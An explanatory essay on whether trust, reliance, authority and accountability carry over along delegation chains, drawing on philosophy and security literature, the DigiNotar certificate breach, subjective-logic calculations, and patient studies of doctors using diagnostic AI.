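# Does trust carry over when AI joins a chain of delegation?

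## Trust, reliance and accountability in a chain

A delegation chain is a series of parties, each of which hands all or part of a task to the next. Most such chains involve no computers, as when a client instructs a solicitor who briefs a barrister, or a builder takes on a house and leaves the wiring to an electrician. But many now include artificial intelligence (AI). A patient consults a doctor, who consults a diagnostic model. A user gives a job to an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as using software tools. That agent (the orchestrator) splits up the job and hands the parts to other AI agents (its subagents). The patient and the user are the principals, the people for whom the rest of the chain acts.

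People tend to use the word "trust" for several different questions about delegation. One is whether a patient who trusts her doctor also trusts the model the doctor uses. Others are whether a user's permission for an agent to change files extends to its subagents, and who has to answer for it if a subagent deletes the wrong thing. Four terms help separate these questions. *Trust* is willingness to depend on someone for a given matter despite the possibility of being let down. *Reliance* is actually depending on someone's work, whether or not one knows of them or trusts them. *Authority* is permission to act, from someone entitled to give it. *Accountability* is the obligation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences.

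Trust, permission, accountability and reliance usually occur together, but they can separate. A patient may trust her sister, who is a nurse, more than she trusts her surgeon, yet give only the surgeon permission to operate. A lender who insists on a guarantor gets someone accountable for the debt without having to trust the borrower. A patient whose doctor acts on a model's output relies on that model even if she has never heard of it and so can hardly trust it.

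In *Living in an Impossible World*, a paper on the design of secure online systems, Christianson (2013) describes a case of reliance without trust. Alice needs a security certificate for her software. Bob has the authority to issue it and relies on Carol to run the tests, so Alice relies on Carol as well. But the tests are public, so if Alice has the skill, she can repeat them and check whether Bob acted correctly. She is then not exposed to his carelessness or bad faith in the way she would be if she had to trust him. Christianson also distinguishes trusting someone from thinking them trustworthy. Alice may trust Bob because she has no better alternative, or because an insurer has agreed to cover her losses if he misbehaves.

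*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) gives a more physical example of that last point. During a fire drill, people refuse to climb down from a third-floor window on a rope that looks rotten, but in a real fire they take it. They think the rope is no safer than before, but they are more willing to depend on it because the alternative is worse. Trust in the sense defined above is this willingness, so a patient who goes along with her doctor's use of a model may just want treatment and have no view of the model's accuracy.

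### Why trust does not pass along by itself

Trust would be transitive if, whenever A trusts B and B trusts C, A also trusts C. Computer security specialists often talk as if it were. A Columbia University lecture slide headed *Transitive Trust* states the rule in those terms and adds that A often doesn't know this. But if trust is a kind of willingness, it is hard to see how someone could have it without knowing whom it concerns.

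Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, objected to any account that lets B add to A's trust assumptions without A's consent or even A's knowledge. In a later paper, Christianson calls this "promiscuous" transitivity. Suppose Alice believes that Rob is out to steal from her, and Bob decides to trust Rob. If trust were transitive in this way, Alice would now trust Rob too, and if Bob kept his decision to himself, she might not find out until Rob had stolen from her. This is absurd as a description of trust, but it correctly describes reliance. When Alice relies on Bob to do something and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. On this reading, the Columbia slide is about reliance, although it uses the word "trust".

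Exposure to other people's failures therefore spreads easily down a chain. Christianson gives the example of buying an e-book, where the seller, rights owner, website host, payment service and file delivery company may all be different parties. The buyer depends on all of them, though they have probably thought about only one.

In another of his examples, Bob trusts Carol to service his car, which she has always done very well, and he recommends her garage to Alice. But Carol gives Bob good service because she is attracted to him, and Alice gets worse service. Nobody has lied to Alice, and Bob's trust in Carol is justified. But his evidence is all about how Carol treats him, and her reason for treating him well does not apply to Alice. A doctor who has seen a model do well on her own patients may be in Bob's position when a colleague at a different kind of hospital asks her about it.

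The garage shows that an honest, well-founded recommendation can mislead. For the stronger claim, that A's trust in C does not follow logically from the other two relations, Christianson turns to a small formal model. A trusts B about X if, whenever A believes that B says X, A believes X. He splits this into two assumptions:

- *Competence*: if A believes that B believes X, then A believes X.
- *Honesty*: if A believes that B says X, then A believes that B believes X.

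Alice might try to reason her way to trusting Carol, who has just told her X. She thinks that if Bob knew what Carol had said, he would believe X, because he trusts Carol. Since Bob is competent, she concludes that X is true. But Alice never used the assumption that Bob is honest. Her argument would work equally well if he were a liar, which suggests an earlier mistake.

The faulty step is the one about what Bob would believe. Suppose Carol holds a back-up copy of Bob's cryptographic key and faces a shutdown while he is offline. She can broadcast the key so that he still has access to it, or destroy it so that nobody else ever does. Bob has a policy about this, which Carol knows and Alice doesn't. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Alice believes the message, but Bob understands from it that Carol has destroyed the key. Alice now believes something false, but Carol's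 honesty towards Bob never included a promise to be honest with Alice. Bob hasn't betrayed Alice's trust either, because he has said nothing to her.

Alice can still reasonably trust Carol. Christianson denies only that she does so automatically. He also draws no clear line between people and the automated agents acting for them. He suggests that anyone uneasy about software having beliefs can read "believes" as "is authorised to act as if". On that reading, the argument also applies to an orchestrator that accepts a subagent's output, and it becomes partly about authority.

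### Scope, and trust in someone's referrals

Jøsang states some of the conditions under which trust passes along a chain. Trust always has a scope, the matter for which one party trusts another. In his example, Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car. It doesn't follow that Alice trusts Eric with her child, or even with her own car, since so far she has trusted Bob only as a babysitter. Permissions also have a scope, so permission to read a file doesn't include permission to delete it.

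Suppose instead that Alice asks Bob where to take her car. She then has what Jøsang calls referral trust in him, which is trust in someone's judgment about who else can do the task. Functional trust is trust that someone can do the task itself. Bob may be a good judge of garages even if he can't repair cars. For trust to pass down a chain, the last link has to be functional trust and every earlier link has to be referral trust. If Bob knows no mechanics but sends Alice to Claire, who recommends Eric, then Alice needs referral trust in Bob, Bob needs it in Claire, and only Claire needs functional trust in Eric. The scope of the last link must also fall within the scope of all the links before it. If Alice trusts Bob's advice about mechanics, that covers his advice about who can change a wheel, but if she trusts his advice only about wheels, it doesn't cover gearboxes. Bob also has to tell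 Alice about Eric, because the chain fails if nobody mentions the next party.

AI chains seem likely to fail these conditions at the first link. A patient ordinarily has functional trust in her doctor, meaning she thinks the doctor can work out what is wrong with her. She may never have asked whether the doctor is good at choosing diagnostic software, which is a different skill. If Jøsang is right, her functional trust in the doctor, however strong, does not extend to the model. The user of an AI agent is in a similar position, since she may have seen the agent do good work without ever seeing how well it chooses others to do the work.

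Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In the garage example, Alice has referral trust in Bob, Bob has functional trust in Carol, the scope is car servicing throughout, and Bob recommends Carol to Alice, but Alice still gets poor service. The real scope of Bob's trust seems to have been "servicing Bob's car", which doesn't cover Alice's. Neither of them could have known that beforehand, so defining the scope more narrowly is little help to someone deciding where to take a car.

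### What another person's trust is worth

The philosopher Alfano, in *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, is more hopeful about transitivity. He treats a community as a network of people who trust one another for some shared purpose, and he counts transitivity and mutual trust among the properties of an ideal one. He concedes that few communities meet this ideal, and that those that do tend to have three to fifteen members. Where everyone knows everyone, trust can be literally transitive. Presumably this is because each member has had the chance to form a direct opinion of all the others, in which case their trust may not depend on the chain at all.

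Larger groups need what Alfano calls vicarious trust. X vicariously trusts Y through M when X trusts M about some matter, M trusts Y about it, and X trusts M's judgment about who is trustworthy. This last condition is in effect Jøsang's referral trust. Vicarious trust also requires that X would keep trusting Y if she came to know Y directly. Alfano imagines a boss who trusts an employee with a task, and an employee who subcontracts part of it to someone the boss distrusts. The boss has been relying on the subcontractor without knowing it. When she finds out, she doesn't start trusting the subcontractor, and she probably stops trusting the employee, whose judgment she now doubts. For the same reason, people avoid lending a car to a friend who is likely to lend it to a stranger.

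Even where trust is not vicarious, Alfano holds that if C trusts B and B trusts D, then C has a *pro tanto* reason to trust D, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Part of his argument is that if B wishes C well and has good sense, he will not send her to someone he expects to betray her, because that would defeat his own aim. The other part concerns competence. Alfano cites *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, for the claim that people skilled in a field tend to be good at judging who else is skilled in it. Pianists are better than most people at judging pianists, and doctors at judging doctors, especially within their own specialty.

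That argument works only within a field. Bob is a satisfied customer, not a mechanic, so it gives Alice no reason to accept his choice of garage. A cardiologist is well placed to judge another cardiologist, but it is less clear that she is well placed to judge a diagnostic model. She can probably recognise a foolish diagnosis, which is useful, but judging how often the model goes wrong on patients unlike hers requires knowledge of statistics and software as much as cardiology. For people with no competence in the field, the argument suggests whom to ask but doesn't help them judge the answer.

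So Alfano and Christianson disagree less than it first appears. Christianson denies that we can infer trust in the last person in a chain from the trust between each pair, which is compatible with Alfano's view that the chain gives us a reason to trust that person, though one that can fail. Alice did have some reason to use Carol's garage, but it wasn't good enough.

Accountability can strengthen such a reason. In Alfano's usage, B vouches for D when B makes himself accountable for any failure by D, whether through betrayal or incompetence. C then knows who must answer to her, whereas a bare recommendation would leave her to bear the loss. Christianson even allows that one notion related to trust is transitive. Clarke and colleagues named it Trust*, and in it the parties act as underwriters for one another. It makes sense that this is the exception, because Alice need not think well of Carol,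 or know that she exists, if someone Alice knows has promised to make good the damage.

### Experts whom the client cannot check

Alice could learn about cars with some effort, but most patients will never learn medicine. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asked how it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word when one has none of the evidence and might not understand it. His answer is that the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe the claim. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for instance that she has carried out the long inquiry the question needs. They are not evidence for the claim itself, because hearing that the expert has evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim. From this Hardwig infers that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence.

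A patient who suspects that her doctor is incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know to settle the matter. She can ask other doctors, but then she relies on them, which only lengthens the chain. Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer to experts, and he points out that scientists do so too. One physics article he discusses had 99 authors and rested on 47 recorded events. Some 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was produced. He thinks that either people can know things "vicariously" or it is the group that knows.

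The intermediary has to be competent and honest, because the layperson cannot test what she says. Hardwig lets the layperson refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He observes that such suspicions do more damage when they come from outsiders than from peers, who can examine the argument instead. He says little about accountability. He also requires that somebody at the end of the chain hold the evidence, which is awkward for a doctor who uses a model. If she has not examined what supports the model's output, the evidence must lie with whoever tested the model or with the model itself, and it's unclear whether a model can hold evidence in the sense he intends.

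The sociologist Giddens, in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), describes how this deference works day to day. He uses "expert systems" to mean organised bodies of expertise such as medicine, not software, and "access points" to mean encounters between lay people and those who represent such a system. He writes that everyone knows they are really trusting the system, not the individual who represents it. Yet patients have to judge mostly by the individual's manner. A doctor's solemn professionalism reassures them much as an airline crew's studied calm reassures passengers, and that calm probably matters as much as any announcement of safety statistics. Professionals keep the rest of their work out of patients' sight, partly because it takes concentration and partly because patients who knew about all the mistakes made on the wards would be less likely to trust so implicitly.

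If that is right, a doctor can start using a model backstage without changing anything the patient responds to. The patient's reliance changes, but her trust stays the same. Giddens also thinks that trust in such systems is often more a tacit acceptance of circumstances that leave few alternatives than a leap of commitment. For example, people who dislike what is in tap water can drink bottled water, but refusing piped water altogether would be extreme. It is therefore risky to infer from a patient turning up for her appointment that she is willing to depend on everything involved in her care. Unlike Hardwig, Giddens addresses answerability. He says that codes of professional ethics, some backed by legal sanctions, help members of a profession trust one another. Because a model belongs to no profession, such a code can apply to it only through the people who use it.

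Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, reads Hardwig as leaving the layperson's trust "blind", and replies that a novice who shares none of the experts' evidence can still have reasons for believing one expert over another. The novice can watch them argue and notice that one keeps producing rebuttals that the other doesn't answer. She can also look at their credentials, or at who pays them. Goldman cites a study of research reports on cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors.

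Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the best guide for a novice. Novices can sometimes check an expert's answers later, even if they couldn't judge them when they were given. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Similarly, a patient who knows no medicine can often see whether a treatment worked. Goldman admits that a novice will only occasionally have such a record available. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's history.

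Agreement among experts is trickier, and his treatment of it bears directly on chains. Say that X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. How far this should move a novice towards H depends on how much likelier their shared belief is if H is true than if H is false. That ratio is the product of two fractions:

P(X believes H, given H) / P(X believes H, given not-H)

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and not-H)

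If Y adopts whatever X thinks, the top and bottom of the second fraction both equal 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y follows X only 80 per cent of the time, as long as Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, so a guru with a thousand slavish disciples counts as one opinion. Jøsang similarly recommends that people base their referrals on first-hand experience and not on other people's referrals.

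If X is a diagnostic model and Y is a doctor, the doctor's agreement adds evidence of her own only if she would catch some of the model's mistakes. Her patient hears the diagnosis from a qualified physician either way, and has no obvious way of telling whether she checks the model's output or signs off on whatever appears on the screen. Knowing that she is competent and honest wouldn't settle this, because she may still be too busy that afternoon to check.

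## Website certificates: a system built to pass trust along

If trust carries over well anywhere, it should do so in the certificate system behind secure websites, which engineers designed to pass trust along so that strangers can deal with one another. The system needs no AI, and each handover leaves a signature that software can check. The chain from patient to doctor to model wasn't designed for this purpose, and the patient can't inspect its links.

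### How a browser accepts a site it has never met

Suppose someone opens her bank's website for the first time. The bank holds a secret private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a message came from the holder of the private one. But an impostor can publish a key too and call it the bank's. So the bank goes to a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a site and then signs a certificate, which is a file stating that this key belongs to this site. The browser then goes through roughly these steps:

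1. It receives the site's certificate and checks the signature against the public key of the authority that issued it.
2. If that authority is an intermediate one, a higher authority has signed its certificate in turn, so the browser checks that signature as well.
3. It continues upwards until it reaches a root authority, one that the maker of the browser or operating system has put on a built-in list.
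4. It may also query a server run by the issuing authority to find out whether the authority has since revoked the certificate.

Engineers say that the browser "trusts" the roots, meaning that it accepts their signatures. The person using it mostly just relies on them, since few people ever look at the list. If she trusts anyone here, it is the browser's maker, and this is referral trust in its choice of authorities. An authority's certificate is also a referral, because it leads the browser to accept what that authority says about other people's keys. Only the last certificate concerns the bank, and it covers only whose key this is, not whether the business is honest. Jøsang recalls that banks used to tell customers to look for a padlock symbol in the browser, until fraudsters set up imitation sites and browsers showed the padlock there too.

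Christianson uses a small hierarchy to show how much a client has to assume. Authority A sits above authorities B and C. Edwina is a client of B, and George, whom she has never met, is a client of C. Edwina wants George's public key. She trusts B to supply it, and B trusts A to supply it, but only C knows it. So Edwina has to assume that A trusts C, although she has had no dealings with C. A client of C who wants Edwina's key has to make the same assumptions in the other direction, from C up to A and down to B. Trust between authorities therefore has to run both ways. If it is also transitive, every authority trusts every other, and each client ends up trusting the whole tree. Christianson calls the hierarchical approach "hopelessly risky" at this point.

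Browsers start from a list of root authorities rather than a local authority, but their users are no better off. In general, any authority on the list can vouch for any site, so a user depends on all of them, including those that have never sold a certificate to any site she usually visits.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into its web servers, and by 1 July had reached the part of the network that held its certificate servers. The intruder issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. Browsers accepted the forgeries' signatures because they were made with DigiNotar's own keys. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT's investigation, identified 531 forgeries and warned that the list was incomplete. Fox-IT's interim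 report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists the names on them, which include Google, Facebook, Skype, Microsoft's update service, the CIA and Mossad. Another 187 carried the names of other authorities' roots, though Prins believed that these were ordinary certificates that could not sign others.

DigiNotar discovered the forgeries on 19 July, after a broken automatic test that compared issued certificates with office records was repaired. The company revoked the forgeries it knew about, and by the end of the month its staff thought they had contained the problem, but they had missed a certificate valid for any google.com address. In August an attacker used it to get between Google and users who were almost all in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses. Of these, 95 per cent were Iranian, and most of the others they sampled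 were relays that people use to hide their location. The number of people affected is uncertain, because people can share an address or use several. The attacker could probably read these users' Gmail, and anyone who can read a person's email can usually reset that person's other passwords.

The status check in step 4 didn't expose the fake certificate. Prins explains that a status server normally answered "good" for any certificate it had no record of, and DigiNotar had no record of this one. The query also went to DigiNotar, which had issued the certificate, so the check wasn't independent. The warning came on 28 August from a Gmail user in Iran, who reported on a Google forum that the Chrome browser had blocked the site. Chrome compares any Google certificate with a list of genuine ones built into the browser, as Securosis' *SSLpocalypse part XXII* describes, so its check of Google's sites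 didn't rely on DigiNotar alone.

Browser makers withdrew their trust within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing the company from Firefox altogether: DigiNotar had known of forged certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, although some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site; nobody could say how many there were; and attackers were already using them. Earlier that year another authority, Comodo, had also issued false certificates, but it contained the problem and reported it immediately, so Mozilla blocked only those certificates and kept accepting the rest. Fox-IT found the same intruder's signature text in both break-ins. Comodo kept its place largely because it accounted for its failure. DigiNotar could not have given a full account even if it had wanted to, because it kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, so even a clean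 log was not reliable evidence.

At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the government under the state's own root. The government's computer emergency team had judged that the intruder had not reached these. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assessment, and Mozilla ended the exemption the same week. Mozilla had relied on a national government's assessment of a company in that government's own programme, which seems reasonable, but the assessment stood for only a few days.

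Deleting DigiNotar's root was not enough, because a browser could still find a valid path to DigiNotar's certificates if another authority had also signed them. Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) therefore announced that Firefox would explicitly distrust the root and several intermediates. Forstrom (2011) reported in *Microsoft updates Security Advisory 2607712* that Microsoft had likewise used an automatic update to move five DigiNotar roots into a store of untrusted certificates. When any of many parties can vouch for someone, a person who stops trusting him may still end up accepting him on a third party's word.

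A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. One reader of Mozilla's announcement complained that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner, at the expense of DigiNotar's innocent customers. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to be included in Mozilla's products, and that keeping it would have endangered far more people than removing it harmed.

The reforms that followed have been of mixed value. In 2012 the European Commission proposed a regulation on website certificates. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* says it mainly put them under the rules that already governed "qualified" certificates, the kind used for legally binding electronic signatures, and argues that this would not fix the systemic failures. DigiNotar's history supports the criticism, since it issued qualified certificates under those rules and the intruder took over that server too.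 After the proposal, it emerged that the Turkish authority TURKTRUST had mistakenly issued two certificates that let their holders sign for any site. This handed over referral power, and the permission tokens proposed for AI agents aim to keep such handovers from going too far. Someone used a certificate issued in Turkey to try to intercept Google's traffic, and Chrome's built-in list probably caught it again.

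A more general remedy is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of certificates. Since 2018 Chrome has required newly issued certificates from public authorities to appear in these logs, and site owners can search them for certificates they never ordered. An authority can still sign a false certificate, but the logs make it much harder to hide. Outsiders can also use them to check an authority without asking it.

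### Multiplying along the chain

A browser accepts a signature or rejects it, with nothing in between. People usually have degrees of confidence, and the simplest way to pass these along is to treat each one as a probability and multiply. If each of five links is 90 per cent reliable, the chain as a whole is reliable with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

A chain of five good links is reliable only a little more than half the time. But if each link is 99 per cent reliable, the whole chain is about 95 per cent reliable.

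Richters and Peixoto (2010), in *Trust transitivity in social networks*, asked what this rule implies for very large networks. In a sparse network, where each member deals directly with only a few others, the typical distance between two members grows with the logarithm of the network's size. If every link has a value below 1, the product along even the shortest path shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Average trust stays above zero only if enough of the links have a value of exactly 1, which they call absolute trust, and it drops abruptly to zero when the fraction of such links falls below a threshold. Without such links, trust still declines slowly as the network grows. If each member knows ten others and reaches a hundred at the second step, their formula puts two members of a ten-million-person network about six links apart, and 0.9 multiplied six times is still 0.53.

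Certificates avoid the decline because browsers treat every valid signature as absolute. This lets the system cover the whole web, but it also meant that browsers accepted DigiNotar's forgeries as readily as genuine certificates. The chains are short, often two or three signatures, so the greater danger is the number of authorities. Suppose a browser accepts 100 of them, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being breached in a given year. If breaches are independent, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one authority will be breached that year and somebody will be able to forge a certificate for the user's bank.

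Users can also vouch for one another without a central authority, as they do in the encryption program PGP by signing one another's keys. Richters and Peixoto compared two ways of distributing trust over the PGP network. Concentrating it on heavily connected authorities gave higher average trust, but favoured poorly connected members whom an authority happened to vouch for. Spreading it through communities favoured members with a moderate number of connections, at the expense of the authorities and those poorly connected members. Both approaches are open to Christianson's objection, which he extends to PGP, that users take on risks from people they don't know about.

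When several paths lead to the same person, multiplying the trust values along each path can give different answers. In one of Richters and Peixoto's examples, Alice wants to know how much to trust Bob, and Chuck trusts Bob at 0.6. Alice trusts Chuck directly at only 0.3, which gives 0.18. But she trusts Dave completely, and Dave trusts Chuck at 0.9, which gives 0.54. Richters and Peixoto see no reason in principle to prefer either answer. Their own measure takes the best path to each person who knows Bob directly, then averages those people's opinions of Bob, weighted by the trust along each path. With a second acquaintance of Bob's included, it gives about 0.4. The measure still uses Dave's opinion of Chuck and ignores Alice's, which is odd if Alice has good reasons for hers.

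### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability also doesn't distinguish a bad record from no record. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013) contrasts a fair coin with the question of whether a planet in a distant solar system has life. Someone might give both a probability of 0.5 while knowing a lot about the coin and almost nothing about the planet. Subjective logic therefore splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to 1.

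Suppose A's referral trust in B is (0.9, 0, 0.1). A mostly accepts B's recommendations, has nothing against them, and is a little unsure. B's functional trust in C is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Jøsang "discounts" B's opinion by A's opinion of B:

| Part of A's opinion of C | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A's belief in B × B's belief in C | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Disbelief | A's belief in B × B's disbelief in C | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
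| Uncertainty | A's disbelief in B + A's uncertainty about B + (A's belief in B × B's uncertainty about C) | 0 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 |

A is less sure about C than B is, but no more negative. Belief is still eight times disbelief, and the amounts lost from both have become uncertainty. Five links of (0.9, 0, 0.1) likewise give (0.59, 0, 0.41). The 0.59 is the same as before, but the other 0.41 now represents A's uncertainty, which is a reason to find out more before deciding not to trust.

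The calculation shows why Jøsang requires referral trust at every link but the last. A's 0.9 measures how far A accepts what B says about others, so it makes sense to multiply it by B's opinion of C. If A's 0.9 rated B's own skill at the task instead, the formula would still produce 0.72, but the result would be meaningless. The same problem arises if C passes the job to D without saying so, because B's 0.8 rated C's work, and A now needs an opinion of how well C chooses other people.

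Jøsang doesn't think there is one correct formula, because trust is a state of mind and people can mean different things by distrust. Suppose A's opinion of B is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and B's opinion of C is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) as before. If A thinks B is ignorant, the rule above gives (0.08, 0.01, 0.91), and A has learned almost nothing about C. If A thinks B reliably says the opposite of what he believes, another of Jøsang's rules gives (0.16, 0.65, 0.19), and B's praise counts heavily against C. Both rules use the same two opinions, so A must already know which kind of distrust applies to B.

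A further rule fills gaps in A's knowledge with a base rate, meaning how often people of B's kind prove reliable. Jøsang imagines a stranger in a town known for honest citizens, who asks the first man she meets for a good mechanic. If the base rate is 0.99 and he is certain of his answer, she ends up with a belief of 0.99 that the mechanic is good. Jøsang warns that she reaches this belief without any evidence about the man himself, and suggests using the rule only for the last handover in a chain. Web users were in much the same position with DigiNotar, since most knew only that authorities on the list were generally sound.

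### Advisers who share a source

All these calculations assume that the opinions are independent. If two advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they are both wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of cases. If both repeat a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, they are both wrong in 10 per cent. On a yes-or-no question, when the independent advisers agree, they are right almost 99 per cent of the time. The two who repeat the model are right 90 per cent of the time when they agree, so the client learns no more than by asking one of them. Cases in between are common. If both advisers follow the model on the same half of their cases and judge the rest independently, with 90 per cent accuracy on each half, they are both wrong 5.5 per cent of the time.

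Subjective logic has separate rules for combining independent and dependent opinions. Suppose two doctors each hold the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) about a treatment. If their evidence is separate, Jøsang's cumulative rule adds it up and gives about (0.84, 0.11, 0.05), which halves the uncertainty. If they observed the same thing at the same time, his averaging rule leaves the opinion at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The patient hears the same two statements in both cases, so she can't tell from the statements or the formulas which rule applies.

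The same difficulty can arise within a single network of referrals. If Bob gets his opinion from Claire and presents it as his own, Alice may ask them both and count Claire's opinion twice. Jøsang therefore advises that Bob pass on Claire's recommendation unaltered. He also requires that no party appear more than once in a chain.

Applying that requirement takes a map of the chain. *Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, Pope and Hayward, 2006) offers a method for simplifying a complicated trust network so that a computer can analyse it, but someone has to supply the network first. Someone also has to supply numbers with the right scope. Bob could honestly have rated Carol's garage 0.95, and the figure would still have misled Alice because its scope was wrong. A patient whose doctor never mentions the model will leave it out of her calculation. Under the multiplication rule,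 omitting a link can only raise the result or leave it unchanged.

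## Patient, doctor and diagnostic model

Few patients calculate probabilities when deciding whether to trust a doctor, but researchers can study how learning about a diagnostic model affects that trust. They tell one group of people that a doctor used a model, don't mention the model to another group, and ask both how much they trust the doctor. The multiplication rule suggests that trust should be lower in the group told about the model. However, a model may also catch the doctor's mistakes, which would give patients reason to trust the doctor more.

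### What patients think of a doctor who uses a model

*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024) reports a vignette study, an experiment in which participants judge a short invented case. The researchers invited all 860 members of a patient panel at the University Medical Center Utrecht, and 398 took part in April 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Some imagined being the parents of a baby in intensive care who might have sepsis, and others imagined being a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. In each case a doctor recommended a treatment, either alone or with the support of an AI system, and participants rated the doctor's competence, integrity and benevolence from 1 to 7.

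In the sepsis case, the median rating for competence was 5.8 without the system and 5.6 with it, and the median for integrity was 6.3 without it and 6.0 with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The median for benevolence was 5.8 in both groups, and in the arthritis case all three medians were 6.0 in both groups. Women who read the sepsis case gave the doctor who used the system significantly lower ratings for competence and integrity, while men did not. But only 94 women read that case, and Zondag and colleagues looked for effects of five characteristics (sex, age, education, trust in health care and trust in technology) on three ratings in two cases. With thirty combinations, one or two would probably pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

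The Utrecht vignettes compared a doctor who had a system with one who didn't. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) also varied what the doctor used it for. In their first experiment, 489 people in Germany each read about four visits to an eye doctor. In one version, the doctor worked without AI. In another, the AI highlighted features in retinal images and the doctor made the diagnosis. In the third, the AI also suggested a preliminary diagnosis for the doctor to review. Mean trust in the doctor's decisions, again out of 7, was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with the highlights and 5.00 with the suggested diagnosis.

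Many participants wrote that they feared the doctor would rely on the AI's suggestion, for instance to get through the day's work. Some proposed that the doctor should settle on a diagnosis before looking at the AI's. Schaffernak and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 570 people.

| What the doctor did | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
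| Viewed the images and the AI's highlights together | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Judged the images first, then viewed the highlights | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Viewed the images and the AI's suggested diagnosis together | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Judged the images first, then viewed the suggested diagnosis | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Trust was lower than with no AI when the doctor saw the AI's suggested diagnosis before forming her own view, but not when she saw it afterwards. The vignettes left out whether the doctor and the AI agreed, so participants were reacting to the procedure alone. They seem to have cared about the same thing as Goldman, who gives a second opinion weight only if it doesn't simply follow the first.

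Willingness to follow the advice varied less. In the first experiment, it didn't differ significantly between versions. In the second, only the lowest figure in the table differed significantly, and only from the figures for the two versions with highlights. If trust is willingness to depend on someone, this is arguably a better measure of it than the item with "trust" in its name. But every invented patient had a worrying result that called for treatment, so participants may have agreed to follow the advice to be safe, like the people in Jøsang's fire example who take the rotten rope.

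The differences are also small, about half a point or less on most comparisons, and the participants were 25 years old on average. To keep participants from thinking of their own doctor, Schaffernak and colleagues had them judge a stranger, setting every visit in a new clinic or while the regular doctor was on leave. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a real patient often knows the doctor, or at least the hospital.

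### Trust that goes through the doctor

For *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, Berger, Håland and Solbjør (2025) interviewed 18 Norwegian men whose doctors had diagnosed them with the help of PROVIZ, a tool that analyses MRI scans of the prostate. One of them, whom they call Ottar, said that trust in AI "really comes down to trust in the person". If the experts told him they used the tool, had experience with it and trusted it, he was fine with that and saw no basis for questioning it.

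This is referral trust, and Ottar gives it freely. These men had mostly not asked whether their doctors were good at choosing software, but they trusted them anyway because of other kinds of care they had received. Benjamin, for example, had been very satisfied with a hernia operation at one institution, a joint replacement at a second and shoulder treatment at a third, and he thought the people at the fourth were very skilful too. His experience is a fair guide to Norwegian surgery, but not much of a guide to how well a radiologist handles a model's output.

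The men also set conditions. They would not have accepted a diagnosis from the tool alone; Johan said he would treat it as a suggestion. They found it easier to forgive a doctor's mistake than a machine's, and they wanted a doctor to answer for the result. Tobias pointed out that with a machine there would be nobody to blame. But they didn't want the doctor to ignore the tool. Alexander said his trust in the whole health system would suffer if a doctor dismissed the tool's warning and declared him healthy, and the cancer then developed over the following year. So these patients expect their doctor to know when to follow the tool and when to overrule it, though they can't easily see how well she does this.

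All 18 patients had agreed to the use of AI in their diagnosis, so the study probably missed the most suspicious patients. Several had only a limited idea of what AI was or how their doctors had used it. They trusted their doctors and mostly just relied on the AI as a tool.

Belgian patients gave similar but more hesitant answers. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 men with prostate cancer at a hospital in Liège. About 71 per cent thought AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45 per cent wanted it in their own care. Another 45 per cent were unsure and 10 per cent refused. Twelve of the 51 didn't know whether AI had played a part in their own diagnosis.

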